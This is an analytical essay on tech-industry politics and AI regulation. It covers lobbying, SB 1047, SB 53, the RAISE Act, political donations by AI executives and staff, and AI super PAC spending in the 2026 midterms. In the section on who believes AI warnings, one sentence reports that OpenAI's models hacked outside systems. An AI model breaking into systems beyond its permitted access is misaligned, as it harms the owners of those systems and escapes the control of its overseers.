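Lobbying spending is one way to measure this. In 2025, the top technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million for the first time, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent $26.3 million, more than any other company in any industry, followed by Amazon with $17.9 million and Alphabet with $13.1 million. Healthcare companies together still spent more than technology companies.

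*Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that 11 companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, by Issue One's count. At that rate they would spend about $80 million in a year, but this doesn't mean that lobbying has fallen, because the two counts may not cover the same companies. Meta did spend about $900,000 less than in the same months of 2025. Spending grew fastest at the AI start-ups, rising from $560,000 to $1.02 million at OpenAI and from $360,000 to $1.56 million at Anthropic. Together with Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, these two employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress.

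The industry has been involved in Washington for decades. It campaigned on taxes in the 1970s, and chip makers once relied on the Pentagon for nearly all their revenue. The difference now is its size. By 2024, Silicon Valley's publicly traded companies were worth more than $14 trillion, and four of them were the largest in the world.

A company cannot be countercultural once it is one of the country's dominant institutions, because the counterculture wanted to live apart from them. In the *Whole Earth Catalog*, Brand complained about the remote power of government and big business. Alphabet and Meta, which now have 88 and 86 lobbyists in Washington, are fair examples of that power. An incumbent can still keep the casual clothes and do things that Brand's readers would have liked, such as selling encryption that the police cannot break or letting people download an AI model and change it.

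The other two identities don't depend on a company being small. A company worth a trillion dollars can support higher taxes and stricter rules, or refuse subsidies on principle, as T.J. Rodgers asked business leaders to do. If it does neither, its leaders have made a choice, and it is reasonable to ask why. But much of the countercultural identity would have disappeared even if nobody had changed their mind, because the companies succeeded.

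Some incumbents still present themselves as outsiders. Andreessen Horowitz claims to speak for Little Tech, but it had $43 billion under management in 2024 and was among the ten technology companies that spent the most on lobbying in 2025. Anthropic has a better claim in one sense, since the Pentagon blacklisted it. But its lobbying more than quadrupled in the same quarter, and it was trying to win back the government's favour rather than live apart from it.

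Incumbents also disagree about which laws they want. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill to protect developers of frontier AI from liability for some disasters, while Anthropic backed a rival bill that would make those developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

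## Does political identity predict views on regulating AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and sell similar products, and their employees who donate to candidates have given mostly to Democrats. Yet the two companies wanted different laws in Illinois, which suggests that the industry's politics don't explain its position on AI.

The usual argument has three premises, which people rarely spell out:

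1. Political identity shapes what someone thinks of government regulation in general.
2. That general attitude carries over to AI.
3. The resulting opinion about AI rules decides which laws and candidates a person or company supports.

If all three are true, the industry will fight AI laws harder the further right it moves.

The founders who answered the 2017 survey disliked regulation, even though most of them were Democrats. Party is a better guide to views on regulation in Congress. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, calls overriding state AI laws "the foundation of anything we do" in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). But the argument concerns people in the industry, and for them party was a weak guide even before anyone moved right.

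### Libertarians who want rules on AI

General attitudes to regulation don't always carry over to AI. Libertarians distrust regulation on principle, yet some of the most alarmed members of the AI safety camp are libertarians or close to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose outlook on most other technology is broadly libertarian, began warning about superhuman AI in the early 2000s. Few progressives have asked for anything as drastic as his March 2023 proposal in *Time* magazine, which called for an international ban on large AI training runs, with air strikes if necessary on data centres that broke it.

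He can hold both views because libertarians have never objected to the government stopping one person from harming another. Actions that only might harm someone are a harder case. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, concluded that a state may forbid such actions if they are dangerous enough, as long as the people who lose by the ban receive compensation.

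Libertarians usually prefer to let people act freely and be sued for any damage, rather than make rules in advance. This works when the victims survive to sue and the company has enough money to pay them. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the damage could exceed the value of the company that built it. The company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. In the outcome Yudkowsky expects, nobody would be left to sue. A libertarian who thinks catastrophe is likely therefore has a reason to want rules on the few models that could cause one, while still opposing rules on other industries, such as taxis.

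Other libertarians reject this conclusion. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks an AI system is unlikely to suddenly run out of control. In a 2023 blog post, "Foom Liability", he proposed sticking with lawsuits but making developers pay extra damages whenever a smaller accident resembled that scenario. His plan deals fairly well with the problem that a catastrophe could leave no one to sue, but only if smaller accidents happen first.

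Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and longtime defender of what he calls permissionless innovation, argues that laws written to prevent the worst cases also prevent the best ones. This is a calmer version of Andreessen's argument about lives lost to delay. It is persuasive when the worst case is a bad product that customers can return, but less so when the worst case is extinction, because a government can later relax rules that were too cautious, while extinction is irreversible.

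Peter Thiel's objection seems harder to answer. He told Ross Douthat in 2025 that he worries about the risks of AI, but worries more that fear of them will lead people to accept a totalitarian world government. He has a point about enforcement, because a worldwide ban would need inspectors in every large data centre, and whoever commanded them would be very powerful. Someone who expects extinction from AI can reply that even tyrannies end, but this won't persuade someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand.

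These libertarians disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a state strong enough to prevent one would be worse, though they could agree about everything the government does outside AI. We can't predict someone's answer to either question just from knowing that they are a libertarian.

No survey seems to cover the politics of the AI safety camp as a whole, but two overlapping communities have surveyed themselves. In a 2011 survey by LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, about a third of the roughly 1,100 respondents called themselves libertarian, slightly more liberal, and fewer than 3% conservative. Effective altruists, who try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good, supply much of the camp's staff and funding. In their 2019 survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, about seven in ten respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left,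 and fewer than one in ten called themselves libertarian.

Both surveys are old and were open to any forum user or member of the movement who chose to answer. The surveys suggest that the camp leans left and has more libertarians than conservatives. Technology founders in 2017 had broadly similar politics, yet most of them disliked regulation, so the camp's general politics can't explain why it wants AI laws.

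### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best test of what makes people in the industry support a law, because so many of them took a side on the same text. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and expensive modified versions of those models. Start-ups that built products on someone else's model would mostly have had no new duties.

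The bill would have required a developer to:

- write a safety plan and follow it
- be able to shut the model down
- take reasonable care that the model did not cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers who broke these rules and given legal protection to employees who reported dangers. In August 2024, after companies complained, Wiener softened the bill by dropping a planned new agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue developers before any harm occurred.

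| Who | Politics in 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Wiener | Democratic state senator | Wrote it |
| Elon Musk | Endorsed Trump in July | For |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Founders endorsed Trump in July | Against |
| Anthropic | Chief executive favoured Harris | Asked for changes, then mildly for |
| OpenAI | Chief executive a longtime Democratic donor | Against |
| Google and Meta | Staff gave mostly to Democrats | Against |
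| Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren | Democrats in Congress | Against |
| Gavin Newsom | Democratic governor | Vetoed it |

Party affiliation predicted these positions poorly. Musk and Andreessen had both endorsed Trump that July, but by the end of August they were on opposite sides of the bill. Pelosi, who represented Wiener's city in Congress, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Khanna, a progressive who wants to tax billionaires but also represents much of Silicon Valley, said the bill would punish small businesses. The state legislature passed it easily, but Democrats held such a large majority there that the vote is weak evidence of whether party affected support.

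Musk's support for the bill was the biggest surprise. He called it "a tough call" and said he had argued for regulating AI for more than 20 years. The bill would have covered his own AI company, xAI. It would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, and that could partly explain his support. But he had been warning about AI since long before he started xAI or sued OpenAI. He later led Trump's effort to cut the federal government, so he seems to have wanted less regulation of nearly everything except AI.

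Company interest explains opposition to SB 1047 better than party does. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill, and all had money at stake. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it could drive engineers out of California and that Congress should make the rules. Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, which would have been stricter than anything in the bill. Altman may sincerely prefer federal law, but it was easy to support a licence that nobody had drafted, and OpenAI opposed the first serious bill that could have bound it.

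But self-interest doesn't explain the position of Anthropic, which was smaller than OpenAI and would have had the same duties. Anthropic asked for changes in July and got many of them. In August, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that he was not certain. This was weak support, but the other large developers wanted the bill to fail.

Self-interest doesn't explain the employees' position either. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. Many of them worked, or had worked, for companies that were lobbying him not to sign it.

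Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that a smaller model might be just as dangerous. Supporters of strict rules could accept that objection. Most of the state's richest industry was also asking for a veto, so it is hard to know how much the objection influenced his decision.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

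A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the same computing threshold must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care.

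Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. Dean Ball, a libertarian-leaning writer, had attacked SB 1047 but praised the drafters of SB 53 for their "respect for technical reality". He had just left the White House, where he helped write Trump's AI plan. Neither Ball nor Newsom had changed party between the two bills, so the difference in their responses must come mainly from what the bills said.

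New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path in a single year. Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to CNBC, Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, pressed lawmakers to weaken the reporting rules and penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. She signed it that December, with the maximum fines reduced to $1 million and $3 million.

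Leading the Future then announced that it supported the final law. By CNBC's count, it still spent about $8 million against Bores when he ran for Congress, largely because he had wanted the stricter version. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the super PAC, cites its support for the RAISE Act as proof that it isn't against state laws. That would be more convincing if the group had supported the bill before Hochul weakened it. But the two sides are closer than their advertisements suggest. Brad Carson, who runs the rival group Public First Action, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably override state laws.

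OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed RAISE Act. Self-interest explains this fairly well, because both companies already published safety plans and the law would require little change from them. It is a weaker explanation for their disagreement over SB 53, which would also have required little change from either company.

In October 2025 David Sacks offered a different explanation for Anthropic, accusing it of "regulatory capture", or using fear to win laws that only large companies can afford to obey. SB 53 is a poor example of that, since any company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from its main duties. But the law may still help Anthropic by forcing its large competitors to do what Anthropic already does.

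### Brockman and his staff

News reports disagree about how much Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna have given, partly because the reports cite two different sums of $50 million. Leading the Future said the couple would give it $50 million. FEC records show they gave half of that, $12.5 million each, on 12 September 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists only one contribution for the first three months of 2026, another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

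The Brockmans' second $25 million payment still hadn't arrived by the end of spring (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction" and had no plans to give more. The couple had given a total of $50 million in autumn 2025, half to Leading the Future and half to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

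Brockman's largest federal donation before that was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He may have become a Republican, or he may mainly care about AI law. Leading the Future backs candidates of both parties. Its earlier filings and the second-quarter payments in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggest that by the end of June 2026 it had sent about $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. MAGA Inc. is a partisan group, but it supports a president who was trying to override state AI laws.

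Some of his own employees funded the other side. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven of them gave to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter the network he funds. Others gave to Bores and to Wiener, who was also running for Congress. The table lists these gifts with those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Apart from the Brockmans' gifts to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future, every gift in it went to candidates or groups that want stricter rules on frontier AI.

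| Donors | Recipient | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | FEC |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | NOTUS |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 | Fearn |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC, a pro-Bores group | $200,000 | Mission Local |
| Other OpenAI staff gifts | Bores and Wiener campaigns | $179,000 | Mission Local |
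| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | FEC |
| Five Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million | FEC |
| One Anthropic researcher | Dream NYC | $790,000 | Mission Local |
| Other Anthropic staff gifts | Bores and Wiener campaigns | About $454,000 | Mission Local |
| One Google DeepMind engineer | Public First | $250,000 | FEC |

The OpenAI employees are useful evidence because they have so much in common with Brockman. They work in the same city for the same company, and many of them own shares in it. If Leading the Future's policies are good for OpenAI, those shareholders donated against their own financial interest. But the employees together gave only about $600,000, and the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future alone was roughly forty times as large.

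They also pressed the company directly. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff asked the global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's links to the super PAC, according to an employee cited in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), stating that it has never given to a super PAC or a candidate and that no outside group speaks for it. But Transformer found that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", so the company's links to the group are still disputed.

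We can't conclude that most of OpenAI's staff oppose Brockman. The donors are a few dozen people at a company with thousands of employees, and someone who agrees with him has little reason to add $500 to his $25 million. Mission Local reports that Altman gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who introduced a bill to regulate AI development, but that is so little relative to Altman's wealth that it suggests little commitment.

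### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive and the donors on his staff are on the same side of the debate over AI rules. Transformer counted $5.29 million in donations from people at the company by October 2026, given to AI-related political groups and to candidates in the races those groups had entered. Six people gave more than three quarters of the money, so describing the donors as "Anthropic's employees" overstates how widely the giving was spread, although hundreds of smaller gifts went to candidates and to the company's own employee-funded committee.

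According to Transformer, effective altruism may be part of the reason, since many in the movement went into AI because they thought it was both important and dangerous. Donors at several AI safety organisations gave to the same two candidates, Bores and Wiener. These donations are more closely tied to the issue than employee donations usually are.

But party still matters. All seven candidates on Transformer's list of Anthropic gifts are Democrats. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI because he thought it neglected safety, gave $7,000 each to several Democrats, including Bores, Wiener and two Senate candidates in Michigan. He also funded the issue across party lines, giving $100,000 to each of two super PACs tied to Public First Action, one for Democrats and one for Republicans.

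He gave five candidates the legal maximum, a total of $35,000, and committed $200,000 to the super PACs.

The list also leaves out ordinary partisan donations, such as those of Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown's earlier federal donations were $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and small sums to two other Democrats. In 2026, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. A follow-up article, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026), reports that he also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee.

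Shultz sees this as a convenient rebrand, and the timing supports that view. Blackburn had also led the Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws in 2025, so a supporter of AI rules in either party would have had reason to make that gift. Whatever Brown believes about taxes or abortion, nothing suggests that he and Amodei now disagree about AI law.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action and doubled that in July 2026, citing the risks of increasingly powerful models, according to Axios (2026). Public First Action cannot use this money to influence elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked about the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

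Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's money with Andreessen's and Brockman's in a total of more than $180 million, and describes the donors as a small group with a clear interest in how governments regulate AI. That is a fair complaint about money in politics, but it doesn't fully explain what the donors want, because they have been funding opposite sides of the debate over regulation.

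Google DeepMind's employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races in 2025 and the first half of 2026, by Mission Local's count, but one engineer's gift to Public First makes up most of that. For Google as a whole, Transformer lists $274,451, about 93% of it for Democrats. The largest sums went to Wiener and Bores, but $18,500 went to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator. With so few large donors, these figures show that some people at Google want stricter rules, but they are very weak evidence of what the rest want.

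### What does predict a position

The best predictor of a person's views on regulating AI seems to be how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Thiel both distrust government but differ on this likelihood, as probably do Musk and Andreessen, who endorsed the same candidate in the same month. It would also explain why Transformer found so many safety researchers among OpenAI's largest donors.

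One obvious weakness of this evidence is that it comes from people who felt strongly enough to sign a letter, write an essay or donate money. Nobody seems to have asked a random sample of AI employees about their party, their estimate of the risk and their opinion of a particular bill, which would be better evidence than any number of donation records. Beliefs about risk may also be linked to a person's job. Some people become safety researchers because they worry about AI, and an investor with billions of dollars in AI companies has good reasons to hope that the risk is low.

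For companies, the cost of complying with a bill is a better guide to their position than their politics. Most large developers fought SB 1047, which would have required audits and imposed a duty of care, and the industry found the disclosure laws that followed much easier to accept. Anthropic is the main exception, perhaps because of who runs it. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought OpenAI was being reckless, and they still lead Anthropic, so their beliefs about risk can outweigh some of its commercial interests. A company whose leaders don't share those beliefs will probably treat a safety law like any other expense.

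Party predicts less than either, at least for laws meant to prevent catastrophes, but it may matter more for other AI laws. A bill that gave unions a say over automation, or made companies justify firing people on an algorithm's advice, would raise questions on which founders and ordinary Democrats already disagreed in 2017. Musk and Andreessen would probably be on the same side again over such a bill.

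## What the industry's partisan image does to AI law

Party affiliation explains little about which AI laws people in the technology industry want. But voters and legislators saw the heads of the biggest technology companies at Trump's inauguration, and many concluded that the industry had sided with him, whatever those executives privately believed.

The industry's partisan image can affect AI law in three ways. It can determine which officials listen to the companies. It can change how much people believe what the companies say about AI's risks. And it can turn AI into a party issue, so that politicians support or oppose a bill because of the side the industry seems to be on.

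### Preemption and access to Trump

Since 2025 most of the large AI companies and their investors have wanted preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws. They argue that fifty sets of rules make it too hard to build a national product. But Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so preempting the state laws would have left almost nothing in their place.

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a loyal Trump supporter, said later that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted against the bill because of it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied it to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties, and Amodei called it "far too blunt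 an instrument". Blackburn agreed a five-year version with Cruz but then turned against it, worried that companies would use it to exploit children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Republicans controlled the Senate and the tech right had friends in the White House, but only one senator voted the companies' way. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

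Trump then did what he could without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override state rules, except on subjects such as child safety.

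The executive order is a fairly clear benefit of the industry's closeness to Trump, but not a very secure one. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, and the next president can revoke the order. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order.

Hochul's law is also evidence against the idea that companies lose access to Democrats because of a Republican image. She had just weakened it in ways the industry wanted, nearly a year after the inauguration. A governor has reasons to listen to a rich industry regardless of its politics.

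By September 2026 some senators were offering the companies a trade. Negotiators had a draft bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 29 September, Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

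### The White House accord

That same day, five weeks before the midterms, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they worked, and have a board committee read the results.

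Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in it. The accord said that turning these steps into law might make sense "over time", but earlier that day Trump had promised never to stifle AI's growth.

The people involved disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu also calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". His company, Anthropic, was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court, yet he was included. If partisan image alone decided who got into the White House, he would have been the first person Trump left out. Anthropic was probably too important to exclude from an agreement on frontier AI.

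The companies' partisan image may have affected the terms of the White House safety commitments more than the choice of companies invited. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States would stick to self-regulation, which is what the tech right wanted. But Biden also began with voluntary commitments, from seven companies in July 2023, and his officials were not allies of Andreessen. A government with no AI law to enforce can do little more than ask companies for such commitments.

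The Trump administration has since become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approving advanced models before release. Both measures go well beyond self-policing, even though the industry had spent heavily to win the president's favor.

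### Who believes a warning

When an AI company warns about AI, people have to judge its motives. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen explained such warnings with an old story from the economics of regulation. Baptists wanted American states to ban alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. He thinks many people who fear AI are sincere, like the Baptists, but that chief executives who ask for rules are like the bootleggers and hope for a cartel.

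In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using Democratic states to covertly bring in "woke" AI. Amodei replied that the company had praised Trump's AI plan and that AI policy should not be partisan.

The bootlegger charge has become harder to dismiss since then. By autumn 2026 Amodei was the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, and Basu reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A slowdown that froze every company in its current position would benefit one near the front. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

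The better reply is that a self-interested warning can still be true, and by then much of the evidence no longer depended on trusting anyone who might profit. OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier, a story OpenAI had no commercial reason to want published.

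Anthropic's staff gave mostly to Democratic candidates, which lends some support to the charge that warnings serve the Democrats. But Public First funds candidates of both parties, and Republicans were writing some of the bills. In September, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy wanted a way to shut AI systems down, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

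None of these bills had a date for a vote. A Republican then blocked one from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Touchberry (2026) finds in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally favour heavier rules, but members of both parties are "all over the map".

Voters seem to have believed technology executives' warnings about AI without trusting the executives. A seller who says his product might be dangerous is more believable than one who says it is safe. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a panel at which the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that years of distrust of social media companies had shaped how people saw AI, and that executives' own talk of job losses had made people more anxious.

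The industry's image probably makes people doubt its reassurances about AI more than its warnings. It is harder to say how much of the distrust is partisan, because these companies were unpopular before they befriended Trump. To help find out, researchers could show all participants in an experiment the same statement about AI and tell half of them that the executive who made it supports Trump.

### Voters in both parties

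Republicans and Democrats worry about AI about equally. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In a Gallup poll that year, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

Republicans and Democrats differed more about who should regulate AI. Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Trump was president at the time, so the gap may reflect opinions of him more than opinions of AI.

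Some of Trump's supporters turned against his AI policy. The best-organised protest was about data centres, which house the computers that run AI and which many people blame for higher electricity bills. In September 2026 a group called Humans First sent an "AI Data Center Revolt" bus through important midterm states. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a pro-Trump activist who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee (Talcott, 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*).

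Trump offered these voters little. At the time of the accord, he said the companies had agreed to help local schools or reduce energy costs. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular" and suggested that otherwise they would have to go overseas.

After the midterms, other conservatives tried to separate Trump from the tech right. Curi (2026), in *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace*, reports that they seized on allegations of Chinese espionage around Nvidia, which led Huang to resign as chief executive in November. They included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Oren Cass, who founded the think tank American Compass. According to Curi, figures on the right saw the election as proof that voters of every kind hate AI and find Silicon Valley too powerful. Trump stayed friendly and called Huang a "Legend".

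AI need not become a party issue if voters in both parties feel the same way about it, but voters can still prefer one party's handling of it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points. Climate Power, the campaign group that published the poll, would like Democrats to believe this result. But a Democratic lead is plausible, because Trump had tied his party to the data centres and Democrats could oppose them without contradicting anyone important on their own side.

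### What the super PACs bought

Leading the Future copied a method that had worked for cryptocurrency companies. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that the super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who wanted strict rules and helping friendly ones in both parties. A group like this can succeed without winning every race if legislators fear that they will be its next target.

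Leading the Future used this method against Alex Bores in New York's Democratic primary in June 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million for Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get a more sympathetic candidate.

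The industry then became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a donation can earn the winner's goodwill but can't change who wins. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

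In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI super PACs up to 6 November, while Stan gives $79 million from a different tracker. Gage separates the AI populists, who campaign mainly about who owns and controls AI, from the AI safety camp. The populist groups she names are Guardrails Alliance, which has money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Harris's 2024 campaign helps to lead.

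| Network | Spending | Result in the general election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future (tech right) | $27.9 million for the tech right | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one Florida House race |
| Public First (AI safety camp) | Part of $44.4 million | Four named Democrats won; one of five named Republicans won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (AI populists) | Part of the same $44.4 million | All their targets lost |

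People who wanted stricter rules therefore outspent the tech right, at least on federal candidates. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million, some of it only pledged, and had just over $20 million left at the end. The $27.9 million covers only what super PACs reported spending for or against federal candidates, so the network must also have spent money on other things.

Its largest expense in a competitive race was supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, though Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

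### Why the wave hides the money

The AI populists claim 11 wins out of 11. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so those wins involve only ten people, nine of them Republicans. Because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, almost anyone who spent money against Republicans in close races would have looked effective.

If each of those nine already had a 90% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time even if no one spent any money. The true chance would be higher, because a wave election shifts many races in the same direction. Political groups also tend to oppose candidates who are already vulnerable.

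The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, is a Democrat from a safely Democratic part of Los Angeles, so a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. But he had nearly lost in 2022, before any of these groups existed, and one race isn't enough to measure an advertisement's effect.

Public First backed candidates of both parties for the same reason, which allows a rough comparison. The Democrats Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California all won. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Pete Ricketts in Nebraska won. In Florida, Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer and Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won. That was one of Leading the Future's few good results, and it does not support the theory that voters were punishing AI money.

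A candidate's party predicted these results much better than the candidate's backers in the AI fight did. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without it, and check whether the candidates did better or worse than the national swing would predict.

The money may still have affected AI law through what legislators think happened. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that members of Congress will now fear Leading the Future less. He counts South Carolina as its only competitive race, whereas Gage counts three, but a super PAC that relies on intimidation can't withstand many results like South Carolina's. The AI safety camp tried to support both parties but ended up with allies mostly in one, which makes Sacks's accusation easier to repeat.

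### Was it an AI election?

NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on exit polling like this, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victory at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim, by contrast, thinks AI played a role but decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, found that 1% named AI as what drove their vote, which put it at the bottom of his list.

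Both polls can be right, because a voter may call AI, food prices, health care and Trump all major factors, but most people will name something other than AI when a pollster asks what drove their vote. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% must include people who were thinking about their electricity bill. And a factor can be crucial to someone who has voted Democratic for thirty years without changing that person's vote.

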